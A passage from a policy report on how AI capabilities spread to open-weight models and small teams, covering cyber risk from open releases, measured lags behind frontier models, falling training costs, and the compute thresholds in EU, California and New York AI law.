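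Both are probably right, but about different organisations. Hugging Face's business is hosting AI models, and its engineers can set one up during an emergency. A hospital with a few general IT staff could download the same model but would have trouble using it, and couldn't quickly replace old equipment even if the model found every flaw. The same open-weight release can therefore help skilled defenders a great deal and leave less skilled ones worse off.

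### Whether an open Mythos would have been tolerable

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, argued around early October that some people had been wrong to think in April that a leak of Mythos would be a disaster. GLM-5.3, which he considered as capable as Mythos, had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model, he wrote, there would have been more security incidents, but the world would have been "more or less fine".

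Disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software then surged, along with reports of more hacks, in what some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models &amp; cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim. He largely stood by it but said he was nervous and noted that he wasn't a security expert. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry works with software, and no longer thought "fine" was the right word for that. He also gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

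The events of October are inconclusive. Disclosures can rise without a rise in attacks, and some increase is expected if defenders are successfully using AI to search their code. Lambert reads the reported strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working. He also notes that the cryptocurrency industry, which suffered one large suspected theft that month, had a long history of such thefts before AI.

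It is also unclear how much attackers gained from open-weight models. GuidePoint Security's *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that people on Russian-language forums discussed using GLM-5.2 for hacking after it came out in June, but that many of the AI-written attacks researchers had seen were of poor quality. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that by December AI-assisted attacks had targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it doesn't identify the models involved.

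Lambert's original comparison also has a problem. He inferred what an open Mythos would have done in April from what GLM-5.3 did in September, but by then the Glasswing firms had been searching their code with Mythos for about six months and had fixed many of the flaws that a similar model would find. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release could mean that the danger was never very great, or that this head start had reduced it. Mosk's results are consistent with the head start having helped, at least for the firms in the programme, but they can't rule out that the danger was small to begin with.

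His argument is stronger against the most extreme warnings. A criminal who has found a flaw must still get access to a victim, then make money or cause damage without being caught. These steps take time and skill that the model may not supply. Even a sudden release would therefore probably have led to a growing number of attacks over some months rather than immediate collapse, though those attacks would still have harmed the people whose systems failed.

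### The next window

Closed models have meanwhile moved well beyond Mythos. AISI and outside specialists spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger protection and no deliberately planted attack route. On 1 December AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both broken into it in every completed attempt, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168.

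AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no people responding to the attack. A mistake in the network's set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it thinks the newest models could perhaps break into some British companies' networks without human help.

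The NCSC puts the open-weight lag at four to six months and expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai could push this back, but AISI spent five months on a single test, which shows how little can be done in four to six months. The NCSC's advice includes installing fixes within hours instead of days, and replacing internet-facing systems that nobody can update or monitor. A capable security team could start installing fixes that quickly fairly soon. Replacing old systems takes money and planning, and many organisations that start now will still be replacing theirs when the next open-weight model arrives.

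## What the cases have in common and what sets the speed

The table puts the main cases side by side. Costs leave out salaries, and dashes mark missing entries.

| Follower | What spread | Lag | Cost | Team | What the team borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenGPT-2 | GPT-2's general ability | 6 months | $50,000 | Two students with faculty support | Grover's code; donated computing |
| OPT-175B | GPT-3's general ability | 23 months | $6 million | 11 people at Meta | OpenAI's published design; Megatron-LM |
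| Alpaca | Following instructions | Weeks after LLaMA's launch | Under $600 | Stanford group with five students | LLaMA's weights; answers from an OpenAI model |
| DeepSeek-R1 | o1's step-by-step reasoning | 4 months | — | Over 100 people at DeepSeek | Little; it had its own base model |
| s1 | o1-preview's skill at contest mathematics | 4 to 5 months | About $20 for the final run | Ten people | Qwen's weights; Gemini's reasoning |
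| Open Deep Research | Web research by an agent | 2 days for the program; 289 for open training (by Ai2) | — | A team at Hugging Face | Paid access to o1; its own earlier software |
| OpenClaw | An always-on agent, from one engineer to Microsoft | About 6 months | — | One engineer at first | Other developers' models |
| Olmo 3 | Training a large model from random weights | Still well below the frontier | $2.75 million | 67 named people | A tokeniser |
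| Kimi K3 | General ability, especially programming | 4 to 6 months is typical of Chinese developers | — | Moonshot, a larger company | Disputed |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos's hacking ability | Almost 5 months at the earliest | — | Z.ai, a larger company | — |

The lag seems to depend more on what a team still lacked than on how many people it had. Hugging Face needed only a program. DeepSeek had a strong base model but needed a way to make it reason. The teams that followed GPT-3 needed millions of dollars' worth of computing and a reason to spend that much, and they took longest even though OpenAI had published the method.

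Both teams that spent under $1,000 started with weights that a much richer developer had trained, so a team's low spending mostly reflects how much it relied on earlier work.

The cases are mostly successes, so measurements that cover all the leading models give a less biased picture.

### How far open-weight models lag in general

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It puts the lag at four months for January to May 2026.

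Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which resembles the way examiners estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its basic form, a model with ability C should score

1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where k controls how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known scores, so Epoch AI can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both.

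To calculate the lag, Epoch AI finds the best open-weight model available on each day, then the last date on which the leading model of the time wasn't significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the data and counts the open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag is six months if they must simply have the higher score.

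Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, shows how much such choices affect the measured lag. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro had been out for five months by then and GPT-5 for more than eight, so either figure could be given as Kimi's lag. The uncertainty range for Kimi's score, 148.4 to 159.3, also includes the scores of several closed models from early 2026.

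The size of the gap suggests that four months is a low estimate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, it rises 8 points in about seven months.

Daily averages also include the wait between releases. If an open-weight model is three months behind at release and the next one appears two months later, the lag grows from three months to five in between and averages four. This partly explains why a figure taken on a release date, such as the 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, can be lower than the average.

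Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the lag between closed and open-weight models has roughly halved with each new kind of model. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose four benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model. Open-weight models took 8.5 months in the reasoning era. For agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

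Three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the result depends on the choice of starting model. Opus 4.5 gives a nearly exact halving, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests and gives a slower decline. The 8.5-month figure is also open to dispute. DeepSeek's published scores put R1 roughly level with o1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. But on SemiAnalysis's tests, the original R1 scored 12.1 points below o1, and only the revised version released in May closed the gap.

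### Why the real gap may be larger

Across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models in 2026 were four to six months behind the frontier on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Developers know the public benchmarks and can train their models on similar tasks. On both kinds of benchmark, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, which fits poorly with a lag that keeps halving.

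Epoch AI also thinks its index probably understates the gap, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests. Their developers may tune them harder for public ones. But private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

Even a good score may not reflect how useful a model is. Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined score, but Cloutier and colleagues say their firm still prefers Fable for daily work, partly because of Anthropic's better software around the model.

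The time between finishing a model and releasing it adds a further delay. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they assume, it had the model for 114 days before releasing Fable 5. These delays matter more for judging how much warning a laboratory could give than for judging when small teams will get an ability.

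The largest uncertainty is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model. These lags cover only levels that open-weight models have already reached, so a four-month lag in May doesn't mean that they will catch up in four months.

### Running a model on one graphics card

A team also needs a computer that can run the model it downloads, and the largest open-weight models are too big for an ordinary computer. At 4 bits per weight, a model of Inkling's size (975 billion weights) takes up almost 490 gigabytes, while the best consumer graphics cards have 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory.

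Smaller models have come close. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's ECI in February 2026. That is slightly above Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, and slightly below OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. At 4 bits each, the model's weights take up 17.5 gigabytes and fit on one high-end gaming card, with some room for the text the model is working on. On this index, then, a single card could run something close to the frontier of about ten months earlier.

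The estimate is rough, since the score has a range of 141 to 151 and is for the hosted version. Compressing a model to 4 bits can make it perform worse. Small models may also depend more on benchmark tuning, because they have less room to store facts.

The best open-weight model of any size at the time, Kimi K2.5, scored 148.2. The gap of just over 3 points equals about three months of progress at the recent rate. Staying on one card therefore delayed a team much less than waiting for open weights did. The team also avoids renting chips, so no hosting company can notice or stop what it does.

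### Falling costs help small teams and leaders at the same time

If large developers stopped publishing weights, small teams would have to wait until they could afford to train a comparable model themselves. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown, gives a simple model of that wait. Performance p depends on the money invested, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

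The function f_h turns dollars into computing operations and improves as chips get cheaper. The function f_a turns operations into performance and improves with better methods. When either improves, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect) and a given investment buys more performance (the performance effect).

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train and the cost falls fivefold a year. A team with $1 million can afford it after

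ln(100) / ln(5) ≈ 2.9 years.

If the cost falls thirtyfold a year, the wait is 1.4 years.

The original developer's spending also grows in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. If that continues, the developer will be spending about $3.6 billion on a training run when the small team reaches its goal after 2.9 years. Each dollar will also buy 100 times as much as before, so the developer's new model will have 3,600 times the resources of its old one. The small team will have gained the old capability but, at least in computing, it will be further from the frontier than when it started.

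Pilz and his co-authors first assume that everyone's budget stays constant, that everyone learns of improvements at once, and that a team can use only the models it trains itself. They then relax each assumption. Growing budgets and secret methods both widen the leaders' advantage. Google, Meta and Amazon also design some of their own chips, which probably cost their researchers less than they cost outside customers.

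Published weights cut the wait for small teams from years to the months that Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis measured. So another developer's decision to publish matters more to these teams than any likely change in chip prices.

### How fast costs fall

Without open weights, how long small teams wait depends on how quickly training gets cheaper, and estimates of this differ enormously. Better chips account for a fairly small part of the fall in cost. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. The estimates differ mostly over how quickly better methods and data reduce the number of operations a training run needs.

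In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. They used a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the amount of text it trains on. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing each of these by a fixed percentage a year, and looked for the percentages that best fit models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for recent frontier models is twice as high, at sixfold a year.

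The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. A researcher there took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each of several capability levels, plotted the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. The slope of each line shows how much the compute needed to reach that level fell per year. The median reduction was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the levels the researcher trusted most was about 60-fold.

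Combined with Epoch AI's figure for chips, these rates give very different waits for the team with $1 million:

| Yearly saving from methods and data | Yearly fall in cost, with cheaper chips | Wait for a $100 million capability |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| 6-fold | 8.9-fold | 2.1 years |
| 16-fold | 24-fold | 1.5 years |
| 60-fold | 89-fold | 1.0 year |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. The threefold figure covers an earlier period and leaves out the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow a model's main training, whereas MIRI includes them.

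Another reason is that data is scarce. Few developers disclose how much compute they use, so a trend may depend on a handful of models. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked its results against individual pairs of models, the yearly saving in compute ranged from twofold to 400-fold. The median was about tenfold, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes further problems with these estimates. Some assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. A critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that dropping this assumption could cut one estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Developers also tune models for the benchmarks that the estimates rely on, which would make progress look faster than it is.

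Much of the saving may come from better data, including data written by a stronger model. The same article gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. A small team can repeat that gain only if it has access to the teacher. The fastest estimates may therefore partly measure how much developers borrow from each other, and a team without other people's models would probably see slower savings.

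Gains from new methods can also depend on the size of the training run, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. This may partly explain why the cost of matching GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, fell only about 2.5-fold a year.

Epoch AI's article gives a rough guess of tenfold a year for the overall saving, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's researcher expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% range of twofold to 200-fold, so even he doesn't treat 60-fold as the most likely rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. Comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, avoids some of the statistical problems. The two models used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.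 Epoch AI's article calculates a saving of two- to fivefold a year from this.

A wait of two or three years seems a reasonable assumption for a small team working largely alone. One year is possible if the team can also learn from other developers' models, but then it can often download a suitable model instead.

The cost of running a model has fallen for similar reasons. *The Price of Progress* estimates that better methods cut this cost about threefold each year, after accounting for cheaper chips and competition between sellers. Small teams benefit immediately, because running a model takes no large upfront investment.

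### Whether small budgets eventually catch up

In the example with the $1 million team, the leader's compute advantage grew from 100-fold to 3,600-fold. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that the performance advantage will shrink anyway, because each further increase in compute improves a model less.

They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on a training run, with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.6 times more each year. Chips improve 1.4-fold a year for both, and methods 2.8-fold. They measure performance by loss, which is the model's average error when it predicts text. Their formula is

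loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155),

where C is training compute after adjusting for better methods. The 1.7 is a floor that no amount of compute can remove, because human writing is partly unpredictable.

Both developers approach this floor, but the leader approaches it faster, so the gap between them grows and then shrinks. With these numbers, the gap peaks after 3.3 years at about 24% of the avoidable error both models had at the start. After ten years it is down to 10%, even though the leader spends about $340 million on a run and the meek developer still spends $1,000.

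If the pattern continued for 20 years, the gap would be just over 1%, but the leader would have to spend over $100 trillion on one run. Spending growth must stop well before then. Gundlach and colleagues tested slower growth and a complete halt after five years, and found that neither changed the gap much.

The timing is much less certain than the direction. The gap peaks after three years with the exponent of 0.155 from DeepMind's Chinchilla research, but after about ten years with an older estimate of 0.057.

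People who only want to run a model catch up sooner in this analysis. Gundlach and his co-authors assume that the size of model a user can run for a fixed price per token grows ninefold a year, so within a few years the user can afford to run the best model available. That result also assumes that the best models are for sale to everyone, which is no longer entirely true of the models most capable of hacking.

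Their real-world evidence is mixed. By 2025, models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had closed much of the gap with the best models on MMLU-Pro. When the researchers compared models by size instead, the gap seemed constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

They also acknowledge that the argument is about models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. A model trained by reinforcement learning, or on text written by other models, may learn things the human text doesn't contain. This is a serious limitation in 2026, because much recent progress has come from such training.

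The best objection comes from the same research group. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. It proves that if a measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap between a leader and a meek developer must eventually close. The gap usually remains or grows when the measure has no limit.

Consider a task made up of many steps, in which any mistake ruins the result. If a model makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps, the longest task it can finish half the time has about

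n = 0.69 / ε

steps. A model that fails on 1% of steps can manage 69 of them, and one that fails on 0.1% can manage 690. On a test of single steps, they score 99% and 99.9%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. On a task of 100 steps, the weaker model succeeds 37% of the time and the stronger one 90%.

Both results describe the same two models. A programmer who checks the work after every few steps will soon be satisfied with the cheap model, while someone who wants to hand over a month's work will keep paying for the best one. But the best model's advantage is expensive to maintain. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute.

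Neither paper claims that small developers will catch up soon. Even where the gap must eventually close, it can widen for years first. Secrecy would delay catching up further, but small developers would still catch up on limited measures as long as some improvements kept reaching them.

For harmful uses, the choice of measure depends on what an attacker wants to do. In chess, the strongest programs are still improving, but a cheap phone has long been able to beat the world champion, so anyone who only wants to beat a human gains nothing from a better program. Similarly, a small team that wants to exploit one known flaw in unpatched software needs a certain level of skill, and once it has that, the leaders' progress makes no difference to whether the attack works.

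An attack on a well-defended company is closer to a match between two chess programs, because the defenders can use newer models to find the same flaws first, spot the intrusion and respond to it. How much a small team can do with last year's AI abilities therefore depends partly on whether its target has newer ones.

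## Laws that apply above a compute threshold

Small teams can download or rent models with the abilities of last year's frontier models for little money, but the main laws on frontier AI in Europe and the United States mainly cover companies that train the largest models. The laws identify these companies mostly by a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. Few small teams come near the threshold, and those that adapt an existing model are almost always exempt.

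### Why legislators chose training compute

Regulators can't test a model before it is trained, but developers know roughly how much computing the training will take because they have to reserve chips in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks.

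Compute also depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it trains on, so legislators can use one number instead of two. The Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the best criterion currently available.

A high threshold also exempts most developers from these laws. Kembery points out that because frontier training is expensive, regulators have few companies to supervise and can leave less threatening ones alone. In December 2024, "a handful of companies" were developing models in the European Union's highest-risk class, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

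California's legislature likewise wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Its threshold was also partly a political compromise. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill's supporters made three changes to address opponents' concerns. They excluded models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue at which heavier duties begin from $100 million to $500 million.

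### Who has to comply

| Law | Models covered | Developers with the heaviest duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, usually above 10^23 FLOP | Those with models above 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million | Enacted September 2025 |
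| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Those with revenue above $500 million | Takes effect January 2027 |

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm on a large scale. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model on the EU market, whatever its size and wherever it is based. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

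Developers of less powerful general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data and having a copyright policy. The Commission normally applies these above 10^23 FLOP. It revised its original proposal for this lower threshold after concluding that the smaller models among its examples came from academics and research non-profits, which it hadn't meant to cover. EleutherAI's largest model would have fallen just below 10^23 FLOP, while GPT-3 used three times that threshold. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this level when the guidelines came out.

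California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets two tiers of duties. Developers who train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP must publish basic facts about it on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with over $500 million in revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

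The revenue test leaves a gap because a start-up could raise a billion dollars, train a frontier model before it had many customers, and still have only the lighter duties.

When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, it defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to JD Supra. It also covered distilled models that cost over $5 million in computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law follows California's law on which models are covered, so the separate rule for distilled models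 was apparently dropped.

Illinois lawmakers had passed SB 315 by June 2026. The bill adds outside audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

That month, two members of the U.S. House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft federal law. It combines public reporting like California's with audits by licensed outside organisations, which would also judge whether a company's safety measures were good enough. An aide to Trahan told Transformer that the final bill would make companies carry out whatever the auditors considered necessary. In return, the law would bar states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

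House Democrats signalled strong opposition to the draft, and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too. According to Transformer, it was unlikely to advance. President Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order on government testing of frontier models, but companies take part voluntarily.

### What the thresholds mean in chips and dollars

The Commission gives a simple formula for estimating training compute from the hardware:

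C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is the number of operations a chip can do per second at full speed, and U is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% of full speed, it does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. Reaching the EU's upper threshold therefore takes

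10^25 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 6.9 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, reaching the EU threshold would cost about $14 million, and a team with 1,024 chips would need just over nine months. Reaching California's threshold, which is ten times higher, would cost about $140 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, and they assume efficient training. At the slower pace of Ai2's main run for Olmo 3, reaching the EU threshold would cost a little over $20 million.

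The table compares several training runs from earlier cases with both thresholds.

| Training run | Operations | Share of the EU's 10^25 | Share of California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1's fine-tuning | 1.0 × 10^19 | One millionth | One ten-millionth |
| Karpathy's $73 model | 4.3 × 10^19 | Four millionths | Less than one millionth |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11% | 1.1% |
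| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% |
| Inkling | 1.1 × 10^25 | 110% | 11% |
| GPT-4 | About 2 × 10^25 | 200% | 20% |

Of the recent models from smaller laboratories in the table, only Inkling seems to exceed the EU threshold, and only slightly. The Commission allows a developer's own estimate to be off by up to 30%, so a company this close to the threshold could reasonably estimate a figure above or below it.

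As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold becomes less useful for catching a given ability. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, an ability that once took 10^25 operations would take a ninth as many after two years. That is about 1.1 × 10^24, the size of Olmo 3's run, and costs roughly $1.5 million. At Epoch AI's faster estimate of sixfold a year, the ability would take one thirty-sixth of the original compute after two years and cost under $400,000. Even at the slower rate, the compute needed would fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 after a little over four years.

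EU law defines the highest-risk class by comparison with the most advanced models of the time, so this isn't quite a failure on the EU's own terms. The Commission expects the qualifying level of ability to rise. If a company's model crosses 10^25 but lags well behind the leading models, the company can ask the Commission to remove the model from the class. Thinking Machines could presumably make that argument about Inkling. But a model that is no longer among the most advanced can still be dangerous.

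Distillation also makes the count less informative. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the computing used to generate private training examples, including examples it discards. It doesn't have to count the computing someone else used to train the teacher model, which may be far greater. New York's original rule for distilled models would have covered some of these cases. At $2 an hour and the same efficiency, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4% of the state's general threshold.

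### What happens when a small team modifies a model

A team that downloads a model and fine-tunes it could become legally responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the team generally counts as the developer of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission expects fine-tuning to exceed this threshold only in exceptional cases.

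Suppose five people want to adapt Olmo 3. The threshold for making them responsible is a third of its training compute, or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations. Reaching it would take roughly 255,000 chip-hours and cost $510,000. A run the size of s1's would use about 37,000 times less compute, so it would not make them responsible.

A larger project has to count its compute more carefully. Prime Intellect's work on INTELLECT-3, for example, took about 740,000 chip-hours, including experiments and the time the model spent generating answers. Not all of these hours would count, because for models outside the highest-risk class, the Commission counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the weights.

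If a team cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines replace the one-third rule with a fixed threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model is in the highest-risk class, or a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. Reaching the lower threshold costs only about $46,000 at the efficiency assumed above. A team planning a substantial modification therefore has a good reason to choose a model whose developer publishes its training details.

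A team's duties after crossing the threshold also depend on the original model. If that model is an ordinary general-purpose model, the duties cover only the team's own changes and the data it used for them. If it is in the highest-risk class, the team takes on all the duties for that class and must notify the Commission.

The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a single fixed limit would be more lenient toward those who modify small models. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute, and says the rule is mainly meant to prepare for the future.

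A small team can still become responsible for a model it has hardly changed. If the original developer clearly forbids use of its model in the EU and the team offers a product containing it there, the Commission treats the team as the model's provider. Companies that use open-weight models therefore need to check the licence as well as the compute threshold.

The American laws also exempt most small teams. In California, people become frontier developers only if they themselves use, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute. Downloading a model that someone else trained above that level doesn't count. New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

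These exemptions make sense for most teams, which want a better customer-service tool or a model that knows their industry. But under them, a team could also remove a model's safeguards in an afternoon without taking on any of a model developer's duties, though criminal law would still apply to what the team did next. In the EU, the original developer of a model in the highest-risk class must consider the risk that others will remove its safeguards, and must do so before release if the model is open-weight.

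### Puri's case against relying on compute

Prateek Puri, a researcher at RAND, thinks these rules overlook a growing danger from small models. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), he took over 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, and tracked how large a model had to be to reach several average scores. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

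The highest score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the result applies to modest models rather than frontier ones. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models for the benchmarks.

He then estimated how much computing a criminal or propagandist would need. He began with real cases, including an automated campaign around the Brexit referendum and a business email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars. He split each case into tasks, such as writing posts, making images or cloning a voice, and measured how much computing AI models with fewer than 30 billion weights needed for each task on a V100 chip. Since nobody knows exactly how long an attacker's messages or how large the images would be, he repeated the calculations with many assumptions.

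A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could meet most of the estimates. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates for every campaign Puri studied, and he says a buyer could find them on eBay for thousands of dollars. The Brexit campaign involved only about 50,000 to 100,000 posts, so an attacker doesn't necessarily need a large campaign to attract attention.

The experiment shows that computing power would hardly limit these campaigns, but it doesn't test whether small models would carry them out successfully. Puri cites a study in which open models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group, but he accepts that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough for all the campaigns. It is also unclear how much extra harm the models would cause, since people ran some of the original campaigns without them.

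Lowering the thresholds enough to stop the harmful campaigns would also stop a good deal of useful research and business. Puri measured the computing needed for five ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training a recommendation system, and found that each needed more than any of the campaigns. One biomedical experiment used enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content.

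This comparison is more relevant to chip restrictions than to the EU's threshold. Puri mostly measured the cost of running models, whereas the EU counts the operations used to train them and normally excludes models that can do only one narrow task. But the same problem arises with training, because a threshold low enough to include s1's fine-tuning would also include Karpathy's $73 exercise, and regulators would have to supervise students and hobbyists worldwide.

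Training compute also doesn't measure what people do with a model after it is trained. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) collect examples of improvements that need no new base model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights performed about as well as OpenAI's much larger o3-mini when it used a method that combines many attempts at an answer. A better agent program can have a similar effect.

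### A first filter that can change

The simplest defence of a compute threshold is that regulators need it only to decide which models to examine first. The EU's AI Act takes this approach. Its explanatory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for an "initial threshold" that the Commission should adjust over time and supplement with tests of models' abilities. The Commission can also remove models from the highest-risk class or add models that fall below the threshold.

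The Commission decides whether to add a model by considering the model's number of weights, the quality and size of its training data, and the kinds of input and output it handles, among other criteria listed by the Future of Life Institute. These criteria could bring in a distilled model that used surprisingly little compute. But the Commission must find that the model's abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. That may be hard to show for an open-weight model that matches last year's leader at hacking but lags in most other ways.

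The Commission must also change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026, almost two years after the AI Act came into force.

It isn't obvious whether the Commission should raise or lower the threshold over time. The Commission would have to raise it as training runs grow to keep identifying only the few most advanced models, but lower it as methods improve to keep catching a particular dangerous ability, so no single number can do both for long. Lowering it would also bring in more and more small developers.

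California has mostly chosen to keep its law focused on the most advanced models. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they still cover those models and well-resourced developers. It must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only make recommendations, so changing the threshold would take new legislation. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies or models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might then require another law.

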